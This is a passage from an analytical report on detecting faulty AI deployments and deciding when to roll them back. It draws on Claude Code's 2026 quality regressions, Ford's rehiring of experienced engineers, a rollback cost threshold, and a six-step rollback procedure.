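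OpenAI now says it will block a launch on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. That policy seems right, but one bad launch doesn't establish how reliable testers' doubts are. Suppose one update in 20 is seriously flawed, and testers object to one in five, including all the flawed ones. Three in four objections would be false alarms. The policy could still be worthwhile, since another week of testing does little harm compared with exposing hundreds of millions of people to a flawed model.

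### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Introduced | Undone | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
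| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic had made the first change deliberately, because the tool's reasoning sometimes took so long that it appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. The tests seem to have been accurate, but the company misjudged whether users would prefer higher intelligence or shorter waits.

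The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its approach. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

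Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Suppose, for example, that 10% of sessions have a long break and the bug triples their complaint rate from 2% to 6%. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.4%, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation. Engineers could find the problem by comparing complaint rates for different lengths of break, but only if they already suspected that breaks mattered. If only half of the users had received the change, engineers could have compared the two groups without guessing the cause. Anthropic now plans gradual releases for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

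The company's evaluations also missed the effect of the instruction to keep replies short during several weeks of testing. When the company ran a broader set during the investigation, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Small drops are hard to detect. If a model's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, a comparison using separate sets of tasks needs about 2,900 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 500 per version, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, almost as large as the drop. Testing both versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed.

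InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that some users thought Anthropic had really been trying to save money. That would change the motive for the updates but not their effects. The article also describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Such a shift could serve as a leading indicator because it can appear in the logs before anyone knows whether the edits were good.

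All three changes were faulty updates in that the remedy was to reverse them. Because they overlapped, reversing one could leave users complaining about another. One user reported that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, so a company should check what users receive after a rollback.

### Ford's experienced engineers

Ford's case is the hardest to interpret. In June 2026, Ford executives explained why the company had added about 350 experienced engineers over three years. Charles Poon, vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had "mistakenly" expected AI and a set of design requirements to produce a high-quality product (Rosenholtz, *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*).

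Ford rehired only some of these engineers, although many headlines described the group as rehired. The company's statement to Rosenholtz describes them as internal promotions and new talent. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, says they included former employees and people from suppliers. The engineers train younger staff, review designs every week and reprogram AI tools. Ford kept those tools. It uses AI cameras for inspection at 33 plants and has added more than 100,000 automated tests.

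The executives did not name a headline metric that Ford had used to judge its AI. The evidence of a quality problem came from recalls, which were costing $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. In 2025 the company set a record for recalls in a single year. In June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new cars, up from tenth, but according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), it had also issued 51 recalls that year, covering more than 11 million vehicles.

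Both results could be right, since the survey covers only the first 90 days of ownership and a recall can involve a car designed years ago. Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, called warranty and material costs a lagging metric and expected recalls to fall as newer vehicles replaced older ones, but he couldn't say when. His explanation is plausible, but managers could dismiss almost any bad outcome the same way. Ford could test it by comparing recalls of different model years at the same age. If its 2026 models have as many recalls after two years as its 2023 models did, the explanation fails.

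It is also doubtful that AI caused the defects. The executives didn't link any recall to a mistake by an AI tool. Ford has cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, and The Next Web reports that experienced workers left before they could pass on what they knew. Their departure could have lowered quality with or without AI. Ford also combined its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams under Galhotra in 2023, so the new engineers may not be responsible for all of the improvement.

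It is unclear whether AI tools contributed to Ford's quality failures. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026) is an entry in an automated incident database, whose software labelled seven news articles on the story as reports of harm from AI and four as background. It gave different labels to two Bloomberg pages about the same news. If the tools did contribute, they were probably never good enough, because Ford had built them without enough of its engineers' knowledge.

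### When to act before the evidence is complete

An operator who suspects a fault can roll back now or wait for better evidence. Rolling back now is cheaper on average when

p × H × T > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the fault is real, H is the harm it does each day, T is the number of days until better evidence arrives, and C is the harm done by a needless rollback. The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected harm from a false alarm. If the fault is real, the operator will have to roll back sooner or later, so the harm from that rollback doesn't affect the choice.

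Suppose the home insurer suspects that an update has raised the error rate on its 10,000 monthly claims from 4% to 8%. If it is right, the update is causing about 13 extra errors a day. At $500 each, waiting to roll back costs about $6,700 a day.

| Situation | Days until better evidence | Cost of a needless rollback | Roll back if the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version is ready | 14 | $10,000 | 10% |
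| Engineers must rebuild the previous version | 14 | $60,000 | 39% |
| Previous version is ready and a quick audit is possible | 2 | $10,000 | 43% |

If the old version is ready and the insurer would have to wait two weeks for an answer, a one-in-ten chance is enough to justify a rollback. If an audit can settle the matter in two days, the insurer can usually wait for it.

Narrowing the system's use can be cheaper still. Suppose instead that the insurer gets ten battery claims a day and suspects the system of deciding half of them wrongly. Having adjusters decide these claims at $50 each would cost $500 a day and prevent $2,500 of harm a day if the suspicion is right, so it is worth doing if the chance of that is above 20%. Sending adjusters all 333 of the day's claims would cost about $16,700, which is more than the roughly $9,000 that all the system's errors cost, including those on battery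 claims.

These thresholds are only as reliable as the guesses they are based on, and money is a poor measure of some harms. A hospital that suspects a model is missing dying patients shouldn't wait until there is a 10% chance that it's right before rolling the model back. It should also count the patients the model helps, since switching off a useful system does harm too.

### A rollback procedure

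The cases and the arithmetic suggest six steps:

1. Set the triggers before launch. For each indicator, write down the level that requires action, what the action is, and who can order it. Include complaints from staff, as Michigan's experience suggests. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for clinicians to report concerns and telling them what happened to each report. OpenAI had testers' doubts and good test scores on the same day, and a rule agreed in advance would have made it harder to explain the doubts away.

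2. Release changes gradually and record each one. Leave some users on the old version long enough for slower problems to appear. If several changes go out together, a rollback may still work, but the operator won't know which one to fix.

3. Narrow the scope first if someone can identify the bad cases and the harm is limited. The insurer can send only battery claims to adjusters, and a hospital can pause one type of alert. If the harm is severe or could affect any case, withdraw the whole system and investigate afterwards. A quick patch can reduce the harm in the meantime, as OpenAI's change to the system prompt did.

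4. Keep the old version and skilled people available. Practise restoring the version, because even OpenAI needed about a day. People need practice too, so give them some ordinary cases as well as the ones the system declines. Michigan could pause its alerts because doctors and nurses still knew how to recognise sepsis. Ford had to rebuild expertise that had walked out of the door.

5. Check that the rollback worked. Confirm which version users are receiving and watch the indicator that prompted the decision. Errors from before the rollback may keep surfacing for months, so count them by the date of the decision. Commitments can outlast a system too, like Zillow's agreements to buy homes.

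6. Decide in advance what would justify bringing the system back. The insurer might require good results on 200 recent battery claims, with adjusters deciding each one independently. In the 2026 sepsis study, the hospitals ran the old model silently after switching to the new one, which allowed a direct comparison on the same patients. A silent trial before launch gives the same comparison, though it can't reveal how staff will respond to the new version.

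The levels in the first step have to allow for the detection delay of any alarm based on late outcomes, and they should be hard to change during a crisis. A manager who has promised savings from a system will be tempted to ask for one more month of data, so someone else should have the authority to order a rollback.

### What published cases leave out

All five cases became public because somebody noticed a problem and others wrote about it. They exclude systems that have been failing unnoticed for years, so typical delays are probably longer than the ones recorded here. They also exclude needless rollbacks, because a company has little reason to announce that it withdrew a system that was working well. The cases therefore can't show how often operators act too late or too early.

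Much of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves, which can choose what to explain. Meta's retreat from Project OT is a partial exception, since Reuters reported it from internal documents. In the table, the delay is the time from the start of the problem to the first corrective action, unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Headline metric | What contradicted it | Delay | Action | Likely type of failure | Main rival explanation |
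|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model at Michigan | AUROC of 0.76–0.83 reported by Epic | Nurses' complaints, then a local validation | 3–4 weeks after the first COVID-19 patient; the validation came over a year later | Paused the alerts, later resumed them | Never good enough, and possibly out of scope during the pandemic | Sicker patients and overstretched staff |
| Zillow Offers | Revenue growth and return per home sold | Falling estimates for unsold homes | 3–6 months for a sale price to arrive | Paused the business, then closed it | Never good enough | Managers' push for volume |
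| GPT-4o | Offline evaluations and A/B tests | Testers' doubts, then users' reactions | 3 days | Changed the system prompt, then restored the old version | Faulty update | No serious rival, but the exact cause is uncertain |
| Claude Code | Internal evaluations | Users' complaints | 4 to 34 days | Reversed three changes separately | Three faulty updates | Normal variation in feedback, which Anthropic later ruled out |
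| Ford | None given | Recalls and warranty costs | Probably years | Added experienced engineers and kept the AI tools | Unclear, perhaps never good enough | Loss of experienced staff |
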